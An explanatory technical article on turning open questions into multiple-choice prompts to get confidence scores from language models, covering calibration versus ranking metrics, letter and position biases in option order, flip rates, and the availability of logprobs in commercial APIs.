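# How option order, wording and candidate choice distort multiple-choice confidence scores from language models

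## How an open question is turned into a multiple-choice confidence score

A language model generates text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from that distribution. When a model answers a question, these probabilities seem like a natural way to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Developers want that estimate so that a system can withhold a doubtful answer or pass the question to a person.

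Multiple-choice recasting is one way to get a confidence score for an open question, meaning a question without a fixed set of answers. The model generates several candidate answers, a script lists them under letters, and the model picks a letter. The probability of that letter becomes the confidence score. The method takes little compute and needs no extra training, but the score also changes with things unrelated to whether the answer is right, such as the order of the candidates, the wording of the prompt and which candidates are listed.

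### The probability of a whole answer

It would be simpler to skip the list and use the probability of the answer itself, usually called its sequence likelihood. For a question x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₗ, this is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₗ | x, y₁ … yₗ₋₁)

No token's probability exceeds one, so the product of these probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12, though the longer answer may be just as likely to be true. Length normalisation removes most of this penalty by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them.

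A model may split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. For example, if it gives "Washington" 0.4, "George Washington" 0.3 and "It was George Washington" 0.2, it has put 0.9 on one answer, but no single wording scores above 0.4. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give this as their reason for not expecting calibrated scores from a model that has not seen the possible answers first.

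Wording can change an answer's score greatly. In an example from Jiang, Araki and colleagues' *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), about a man who had practised for months for his driving exam, the listed answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. The probabilities of the example's four wordings add up to more than one, so they cannot be shares of a single distribution. The example therefore shows sensitivity to wording rather than probability being split among paraphrases. One remedy the researchers tried was to translate each answer into another language and back, then add up the probabilities of the resulting paraphrases.

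Jiang and colleagues put lettered options in the prompt but scored the full text of each option, and the models they tested (T5, BART and GPT-2) were still badly calibrated. When asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, T5 put nearly all its probability on respiration, although the correct answer is photosynthesis. Recasting an open question as multiple choice also uses lettered options, but scores only the letter.

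### The procedure

The model first answers an open question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", several times. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to free-form answers in the Google study *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. They drew four answers per question at temperature 1.0, which samples from the model's own distribution without sharpening or flattening it. They also tried asking for several different answers at once, but those answers were worse.

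Suppose the four samples are "Canberra", "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne". A script drops the duplicate, puts letters in front of the remaining three and builds a new prompt:

```
Choose the correct answer to the question. Reply with one letter only.

Question: What is the capital of Australia?
(A) Sydney
(B) Canberra
(C) Melbourne

Letter:
```

The script now reads the model's probabilities for the next token. Say A gets 0.27, B gets 0.54 and C gets 0.09. The missing 0.10 has gone to tokens that are not on the list, such as a line break or the word "The". To rescale, the script divides each letter's probability by the total for all the listed letters:

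letter probability of i = p(letter i) ÷ [p(A) + p(B) + p(C)]

The total is 0.90, so the normalized letter probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The system answers "Canberra" and reports a confidence of 0.60.

Every answer is now exactly one token long, so length no longer affects the score, and paraphrases don't split probability as long as only one of them is on the list. A vocabulary usually holds several versions of the same letter, such as one with a leading space, and whoever writes the script has to decide whether to add their probabilities together. Ren and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3, whose interface returned only the five most likely tokens. Variants of one letter could fill those places and leave the other letters without a probability.

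Rescaling also discards the total probability the model gave to the three letters. If they had received 0.003, 0.006 and 0.001, the result would still be 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The score compares the candidates with one another and is little help in judging whether any of them is good.

### Calibration and ranking

People might want two different things from a confidence score, and much of the confusion about this method comes from treating them as the same.

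The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. Of all the answers that get a confidence of 0.7, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

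ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. To compute ECE, Jiang and colleagues divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little.

The second is ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Selective answering depends on ranking, since a system that answers only above some threshold needs its wrong answers to score below that threshold.

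Suppose a model answers ten two-option questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.95, and four of them are right. It gives the other five 0.85, and one of them is right. Comparing each right answer with each wrong one makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the same confidence in 8 and the lower confidence in 1. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80, which is fairly good. ECE is the average of |0.80 − 0.95| and |0.20 − 0.85|, or 0.40, which is very poor.

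This score works well for selective answering. With a threshold of 0.9, the system answers half the questions and raises its accuracy from 50% to 80%. But someone who takes the scores at face value and sets the threshold at 0.8, hoping for 80% accuracy, gets all ten answers, half of them wrong. A score can also fail in the opposite way. One that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would not help in deciding which answers to withhold.

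### Why letters looked promising

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic first made the case for trusting the probabilities that models assign to answer letters. They used the lettered format shown above to test four models, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and on several other benchmarks. The largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included a few worked examples.

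Calibration was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and has the model write out the chosen one in full.

These were pretrained models, trained only to predict text. The team also ran a quick check on models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that adjusts a model towards outputs people rate highly. These models looked very poorly calibrated. The team suggests that RLHF tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward, which makes the probabilities too extreme.

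A single adjustment, temperature scaling, largely repaired it. This method raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales, so a T above one flattens the distribution. T = 2.5 worked for all three evaluations they tried. With two options, it turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.76 and one of 0.85 into 0.67. Applied to the ten questions above, it would cut ECE from 0.40 to 0.25 but leave AUROC at 0.80, because the answers would keep the same ranking by confidence. (With more than two options, the ranking can shift a little.) Temperature scaling can lower confidence, but it adds almost no information about which answers are wrong. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature would fix.

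A bigger reservation is that people wrote the options in these benchmarks, whereas recasting an open question fills the list with the model's own samples. The same paper reports that models find their own samples harder to judge, perhaps because these answers lie close to the model's boundary between true and false. For these samples, it switches to a different score, P(True), which is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether one proposed answer is correct.

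### Current models, and what to do when the letters are hidden

Many leading models no longer return the token probabilities that the 2022 result relied on. Programming interfaces that do return them give their logarithms, or "logprobs". OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove logprobs from a request unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so logprobs are unavailable for those two models. Logprobs can be missing even with reasoning off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reports getting an empty list whenever the request also forced the reply into a fixed format.

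Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers access to Claude through OpenAI's software tools, lists logprobs as ignored in requests and always empty in responses. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, but Google later withdrew them. When J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why logprobs were missing, the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describe requests that had worked until that day and then failed. Anyone who builds a safety check on letter probabilities from a commercial model should probably plan for them to be unavailable or withdrawn.

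Token probabilities are reliably available for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer who runs one can see the probability of every possible next token, while hosting companies return only some of these probabilities. DeepInfra, for example, returns up to twenty alternatives for each token and demonstrates the feature with DeepSeek-V3.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, pose a further problem that better access would not solve. The working has usually settled on an answer before the model gives the letter, so the letter's probability tends to be close to one even if the earlier working was uncertain. That probability then measures how reliably the model copies out its own conclusion. Asking the multiple-choice question many times and counting the letters avoids this problem and works without logprobs, but it is slow and imprecise. With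 fifty repetitions, the standard error can reach seven percentage points.

More often, users without logprobs drop the letters and either ask the model to state a percentage or sample many free-form answers and measure how much they agree. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. For the sampling method, they drew fifty answers to each question, had a model group them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. The better of their two versions uses half of the samples to pick the answer and the other half to measure its share, because the share would be too high if measured in the same samples used to pick the answer.

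This held-out agreement score had the lowest ECE in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but its ECE was still high on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that these models got right between 5% and 21% of the time, its ECE ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, compared with 0.46 to 0.81 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave matching answers 83.5% of the time on average and was right 48.2% of the time. The chat models of early 2026 were therefore still heavily overconfident on hard open questions by both measures. Wang and colleagues did not test letter probabilities, so their results don't show whether those would have done better.

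### The first results on free-form answers

Ren and colleagues did test them on an earlier generation of models. Their main experiment used PaLM-2 Large, then a leading Google model, on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They marked the answers with a version of GPT-3 that matches human ratings of truthfulness 90–95% of the time. They also tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and tried PaLM-2 on TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts.

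The team used each score to choose among the sampled answers to a question, measured by accuracy, and to distinguish right choices from wrong ones across questions, measured by AUROC. To choose an answer, the multiple-choice method used the ordinary letter probability. To distinguish right choices from wrong ones, it used the logarithm of the chosen letter's probability without rescaling, which the team expected to be more comparable between questions. They did not compute ECE because that number is not meant to be a probability of being right. The table gives accuracy first and AUROC second, both in per cent.

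| Score | PaLM-2 Large, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2 / 39.8 | 67.2 / 40.5 | 65.8 / 49.8 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.8 / 50.1 | 67.2 / 42.1 | 69.4 / 53.2 |
| Multiple choice | 58.3 / 53.2 | 72.2 / 48.0 | 70.2 / 46.7 |

On TruthfulQA, sequence likelihood does worse than chance, tending to give wrong answers higher scores than correct ones. This makes some sense because the benchmark tests misconceptions, and the familiar phrase is often the false one. Recasting the questions as multiple choice helps the model choose answers, raising accuracy by ten points on PaLM-2 Large.

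The plain multiple-choice score works poorly as a confidence score on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC of 53.2% is barely above chance, and with 817 questions the standard error is around two points, so it may not be above chance at all. A developer who used the score to decide which answers to withhold would have done about as well by withholding them at random. On GPT-3 the AUROC is below 50%. It is also below 50% on TL;DR, where length-normalised likelihood does better. However, the model that graded the summaries predicts human ratings only 71% of the time, so the TL;DR results all deserve some suspicion.

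This result is in tension with the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found on the same benchmark, though it does not strictly contradict it, because it concerns ranking rather than calibration and the models differ. The candidate lists also differ, since a benchmark supplies a fixed set of options that includes a right answer, while four samples from a model may not include one. Ren and colleagues named three faults in the plain score: it can change when the candidates are reordered, it works poorly when several candidates are right, and it works poorly when none is.

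## Why the order of the options changes the answer a model picks

A language model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on the order of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The question was which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. With heat in first place, the model picked A, which was correct. The researchers then rotated the list so that each option took a turn in first place. The model picked A every time, so it gave four different answers to the same question: heat, electrical, solar and light. A test that used only the original order would have made the model appear to know the answer.

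This result could come from a letter preference, where the model favours a symbol such as A whatever answer it labels, or from a position preference, where the model favours a place in the list, such as the first, whatever answer appears there. In an ordinary list A always comes first, so the answers alone don't show which preference is responsible. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because new labels might remove a letter preference but would not affect a position preference.

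### Letters or positions

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made the main case that the option letters cause the order effect, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. To measure the effect, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B answered 53.1% of MMLU questions correctly in the original order, 68.2% with all the correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and worst with them at D (60.9%).

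They measure this unevenness with the standard deviation of recalls, or RStd. A letter's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer is at that letter. If a model does equally well wherever the correct answer appears, its RStd is zero.

Zheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to separate the effect of letters from that of positions. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter now appeared in every position, so a preference for position alone should no longer show up as a difference between letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option. Without letters, any remaining unevenness should come from position.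 RStd fell to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC-Challenge.

The letters look like the main cause for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but other models fit this explanation less well. Llama-30B, Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B remained clearly uneven without letters, and Llama-2's 13B and 70B versions became slightly more uneven on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter and position preferences may partly cancel each other out in some models. They conclude that position preference exists but is irregular.

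In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the shuffling experiment on 11 models. The results were inconclusive because the change in RStd varied too much between models to rule out a large role for position.

They also tried unfamiliar symbols. One set was $, &, # and @, and the other consisted of rare characters with no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter. Accuracy fell in every model and most models became more uneven, which suggests that the trouble does not come only from habits attached to A, B, C and D. On three MMLU subjects, they then shuffled either the rare symbols or the option texts while leaving the other in place. Unevenness changed unpredictably in both cases, and they could not say how much each preference contributes.

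The experiment without letters also has a weakness, because it changed the prompt and the scoring method together. A model can't answer with a letter when the options have none, so Zheng and colleagues scored the open models by the length-normalised probability of each option's text. Alzahrani and colleagues tested a method that keeps the letters in the prompt but scores the text, and this also reduced unevenness on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Much of the improvement may therefore come from not having to produce a letter. This fits with a letter preference that acts on the output, but it also means that a position effect that is small in text answers could be larger when the model answers with letters.

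Two more recent experiments give better evidence of position preference. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined models that grade writing by choosing a score from a written rubric. It fitted a statistical model in which the appeal of each choice is a sum of three terms:

appeal = fit to the text + preference for that score + preference for that place in the list

Leaving out the term for place made the fit significantly worse in 23 of 24 cases.

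In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model that can read images chose the best picture for each of 300 prompts. When two-character codes unrelated to order replaced the letters, it still chose the first picture 51.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% if it had no preference. A preference for the letter A can't explain this. Pictures and rubric scores aren't factual answers, so neither this result nor the rubric-score result shows how large position preference is in a list of candidate answers. Still, letter preference and position preference both seem to be real, in proportions that vary with the model and the task, so the view that letters explain nearly all of the effect looks too strong.

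It is also hard to predict which letter a model will favour. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B got 66.4% of MMLU right when the correct answers were all at A and 23.4% when they were all at D. The chat version of the same model did best when they were at B, and Llama-2-13B did best when they were at C. Zheng and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data, which counts against the explanation that one letter was the correct answer more often in the training text.

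### How a letter gets chosen inside the model

Researchers can also look for the two preferences inside a model. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran a question with the correct option at A, then at B, and copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. If the model then answers B, the copied state carried the information that determines the letter.

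In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 switched the answer, while copying it at earlier layers did not. Later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter. A small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, accounted for most of this increase. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model at first gave high internal scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the listed labels only in late layers. This seems to be direct evidence of a bias toward the usual letters, although both models still answered correctly.

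Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked earlier in the prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal state, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, a probe could identify the winning option's place in the list, but its letter became readable only near the point where the model answers. The researchers checked this by reassigning the letters while leaving the option texts in place. The probes could still read the winner's place at the end of the list but not its new letter, while near the answer they could read the new letter but no longer the place.

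So these models seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards. But a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Wong and colleagues found that copying the probe's signal from the end of the list into another run hardly changed the answer, while copying it from the last token before the answer had a strong effect.

In this two-stage process, a position preference could enter while the model compares the options, and a letter preference could enter while it turns the chosen option into a symbol. Wong and colleagues didn't test this idea, since they didn't measure either preference, and they studied two fairly small models.

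When a model selects the letter of its answer, it may also rely on the option's position in the list. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied the attention heads that select the letter in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and found preliminary evidence that they use both the letter's identity and a general sense of "Nth item in a list".

In at least one old family of models, a letter preference comes from a fairly small part of the model. Li and Gao's *Anchored Answers* traced GPT-2's constant choice of A to specific internal modules, and Wiegreffe and colleagues note that editing a single vector greatly reduced it.

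### How often answers change, and where they land

Researchers can measure the effect of order without knowing its cause. Ok and colleagues ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so a four-option question gets four answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen answer, judged by its content rather than its letter, changes between rotations. The radiator question counts as a flip even though the model chose the same letter each time.

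They then calculate the share of answers that went to each letter over all questions and rotations. The standard deviation of those shares, here called the spread, is a common measure of bias. Ok and colleagues show that the spread is the product of two simpler quantities.

Take a question on which the model sticks to one answer. Over the four rotations that answer stands once at A, once at B, once at C and once at D, so the question adds one choice to each letter. Questions that don't flip therefore contribute exactly a quarter of their choices to every letter. Let F be the flip rate, f the share of all choices that fall on a given letter, and g the share among flipping questions only. Then, for every letter:

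f = (1 − F) × ¼ + F × g

f − ¼ = F × (g − ¼)

The deviation from an even share is F times as large among all questions as among the flipping ones. This is true for every letter, so it is also true for the standard deviation:

spread = flip rate × positional skew

Positional skew is the standard deviation of g, or how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions fall on the letters. The identity holds for any number of options and any set of orders that shows each option equally often in each position, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

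Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions in all four rotations.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Choices on flipping questions, A / B / C / D | 37% / 21% / 21% / 21% | 85% / 5% / 5% / 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.069 | 0.346 |
| All choices, A / B / C / D | 31% / 23% / 23% / 23% | 31% / 23% / 23% / 23% |
| Spread | 0.035 | 0.035 |

A bias score based on the spread is the same for both models, but they need different corrections. Model X changes its answer on half of the questions and leans only slightly towards A on those. Model Y gives a steady answer to nine questions in ten and almost always picks A on the rest. Ok and colleagues found a similar pair among real models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA had nearly the same spread from opposite combinations of the two factors.

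RStd has a similar weakness. When every option appears equally often in every position, RStd equals the flip rate multiplied by how much accuracy on the questions whose answers flip depends on the correct answer's position. RStd can therefore fall because fewer answers change or because the changes favor particular positions less. The experiments on letters and positions relied on RStd, so their results are harder to interpret.

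Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. The flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, so more accurate models almost always flipped less. The correlation was only −0.33 for positional skew.

Part of the −0.95 correlation between flip rate and accuracy follows from arithmetic. A question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer, so with four options the flip rate can't exceed four times the error rate. A model that is right 90% of the time can flip on at most 40% of questions. At accuracies of 75% or less, this limit rules out no flip rate, and Ok and colleagues still found a correlation of −0.88 among four-option results in that range. Above 75%, the limit alone can account for the whole correlation. When they compared the flip rate on one set of questions with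 accuracy on another, the correlation was still −0.94.

Uncertainty about the answer seems to explain much of the flipping. Within a benchmark, flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two letters similar probabilities in the original order. The gap between those probabilities separated flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was still 0.76 among questions the model got wrong in every order, so the gap doesn't just measure accuracy. This supports a conjecture in Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* that order changes an answer when a model is unsure between its leading choices and also prefers certain positions. When the leading choices are nearly tied, even a small preference for one position can change which of them the model picks.

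The skew has a different source, which is the model's preference for certain letters or positions. Ok and colleagues estimated this preference for each model from 5% of the questions, then compared it with where the flipping answers landed on the other 95%. The two patterns matched closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87 on four-option questions, where 1 is a perfect match. Scrambling the letters in the estimate reduced the similarity to −0.10. This doesn't settle the dispute over whether models prefer letters or positions, because the rotations always leave A in first place.

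A low flip rate is also no guarantee of knowledge. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every order never flips.

### The size of the effect in recent models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of moving all the correct answers to one letter, using newer models and about 14,000 MMLU questions. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. All these models had their built-in "thinking" mode off, but in the columns marked "reasoning", the prompt asked them to write out their steps before answering.

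| Model | Letter only | Reasoning | Letter only, five examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

The largest gap was 56.9 points, for the smallest model with five worked examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples added a bias of their own, because the correct answers in them may not have been spread evenly across the letters.

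They conclude that larger models and written reasoning both reduce the effect, but their results support the claim about reasoning better than the claim about size. Without examples, reasoning narrowed the gap in six of the eight models they tested, sometimes greatly. It made no difference to GPT-5.2 and doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's small gap. With examples, GPT-5.2's gap was larger when it reasoned. When models answered with only a letter, as multiple-choice recasting normally requires, Qwen3-235B and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 both had larger gaps than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

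These accuracy gaps are only a lower limit on the share of answers that change. If reordering turns 5% of a model's answers from wrong to right and another 5% from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same even though at least 10% of the answers changed.

The effect was often larger in other languages. Li and colleagues asked the same models 1,425 questions in each of four other languages, with written reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish, 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap was no more than 3.4 points in any of the five languages.

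Li and colleagues don't explain the Chinese result. They counted an answer as right only if the letter matched exactly, so trouble with the answer format could have contributed if it varied with position. But the pattern across models is strong enough that a check in English is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another language.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Li and colleagues also make the stronger claim that models with a built-in thinking mode are "nearly immune" to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, they tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. V4 already showed little position bias with ordinary written reasoning, so thinking mode had little left to improve. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the improvement in V3.2.

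MMLU may also be too easy to show the problem. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) gave four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 3, questions from five MMLU subjects with the options in every possible order, using 24,000 calls in all. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that failing to find bias there doesn't show it is absent, because it could not be measured.

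Reordering the options tends to flip answers the model is uncertain about, and a model that gets nearly every question right has few of those. With the same preference for A, it could show almost no gap on MMLU and a large one on harder questions. If thinking mode raises accuracy, it could likewise shrink the gap without weakening the preference.

The exact range of 60% to 95% probably depends on the test. If Tamba divided the calls evenly, each model answered only 50 questions per subject, and a larger sample should detect smaller effects. The lower limit is also doubtful as a general rule, since Ok and colleagues found that flips were most common where accuracy was lowest. But the upper limit is a serious problem for the claim of near immunity. To test that claim properly, researchers would need questions that a reasoning model often gets wrong.

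Some evidence links longer reasoning to stronger position bias. The news site NeuronFeed describes tests of thirteen combinations of models and reasoning methods on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The link appeared in twelve of the thirteen combinations, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had a bias score of only 0.019 overall but 0.071 on the quarter of questions where it reasoned longest.

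Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so this correlation could mislead. To address that, the researchers cut a model's reasoning off at different points and had it continue from there. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the share of continuations that moved towards the favoured position rose from 16% to 32% as the cut came later. This suggests the reasoning itself can build up a bias, at least in a small model.

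Questions with no right answer avoid the ceiling. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in economic choices for four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the estimate from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3, it reversed the direction of the bias. The models' choices also generally became more deterministic, which may explain some of the increase.

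Extra reasoning didn't reliably help with rubric grading either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, the bias statistic for GPT-OSS-20B on one dataset fell from 151 to 43 as reasoning effort went from low to medium, then rose to 58 at high effort. Reasoning often helps on questions with a clear answer, but these results suggest that it doesn't remove the model's underlying preference for certain option positions.

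Ok and colleagues put 535 MMLU questions to three of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, with the options in four rotations, and asked for one letter each time. These models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the team also repeated the original order as a control. Each of the last two columns compares a pair of calls.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answer changed, same order | Answer changed, new order |
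|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as repeating the question unchanged. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear additional effect, of about four percentage points. Much of Luna's 34% flip rate was ordinary randomness, which would have looked like an effect of option order without the repeated questions as a control. None of the three models leaned significantly towards any letter under a conservative statistical test. GPT-6.1 Sol's low flip rate is encouraging, but it comes from MMLU, so it doesn't show how the model would behave on questions it finds hard.

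## How option order moves the confidence score

Reordering the options can change a model's confidence even when the answer stays the same. Take the question about Australia's capital again, now with four candidates. Judged by content alone, the model gives Canberra a weight of 0.40, Sydney 0.35, Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.10. It also has a letter preference of 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.15 for D. The simplest assumption is that the two multiply:

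letter probability of an answer = (content weight × preference for its letter) ÷ (sum of these products over all options)

Ok and colleagues make the same assumption on a log scale, where a preference for a letter adds a fixed amount to the log score of whichever answer has that letter. The table shows the calculation for one order and its reverse.

| Letter | Original order | Product | Score | Reverse order | Product | Score |
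|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | 0.1600 | 0.55 | Perth | 0.0400 | 0.19 |
| B | Sydney | 0.0875 | 0.30 | Melbourne | 0.0375 | 0.18 |
| C | Melbourne | 0.0300 | 0.10 | Sydney | 0.0700 | 0.34 |
| D | Perth | 0.0150 | 0.05 | Canberra | 0.0600 | 0.29 |

Canberra scores 0.55 in the original order. In the reverse order it scores 0.29 and loses to Sydney, at 0.34.

Suppose a system answers only when the top score is above 0.5. Without a letter preference, Canberra would score 0.40 and the system would always abstain. With the preference, six of the 24 possible orders make the system answer Canberra, four make it answer Sydney and 14 make it abstain. In one of the four Sydney orders, Sydney's score reaches 0.55, the same as Canberra's in the original list.

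The radiator question from the previous section shows the same thing with real probabilities. Ok and colleagues report that Phi-3-mini gave A probabilities of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 in the three rotations where it wrongly chose A. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have accepted all three wrong answers. The correct answer, heat, got nearly all of the remaining probability each time.

### When the errors cancel and when they don't

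Averaged over all 24 orders, Canberra's score is 0.39, almost exactly its content weight. But a system reports the score of whichever answer scores highest, and a favoured letter has often raised that score, so the reported score averages 0.47.

A benchmark might contain many questions like this one, with the options in random order. If the content weights are perfectly calibrated, answers with a weight of 0.40 are right 40% of the time and answers with a weight of 0.35 are right 35% of the time. Each of these two answers gets the highest score in half of the orders, so accuracy is 37.5%. The reported confidence is about nine points too high, even though the content weights are perfectly calibrated.

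The letter preference worsens ranking, as measured by AUROC, when it raises some answers' scores more than others. Raising every score by the same amount would change ECE but not AUROC. Canberra, with a weight of 0.40, scores 0.55 at A. On another question, an answer with a weight of 0.60 might be at D, after answers with weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. It would score only 0.42, so a system that withholds its lowest-scoring answers would withhold it before Canberra, despite its higher weight.

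ECE can miss such errors because it compares averages within each bin. Suppose half the answers scored 0.7 are at a disfavoured letter and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are at a favoured letter and are right 50% of the time. Together they are right 70% of the time, so their bin looks perfectly calibrated even though every score in it is off by 20 percentage points.

### The test that found almost no effect

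Ren and colleagues tested whether option order distorted their confidence score. They scored PaLM-2 Large's sampled answers in the default order, then averaged each answer's score over every possible order. On TruthfulQA, averaging raised accuracy from 58.3% to 58.9% and lowered AUROC from 53.2% to 52.1%. On the TL;DR summaries, it raised accuracy from 70.2% to 70.7% and lowered AUROC from 46.7% to 43.9%. They judged the differences too small to justify the extra computation and kept the default order for their other experiments.

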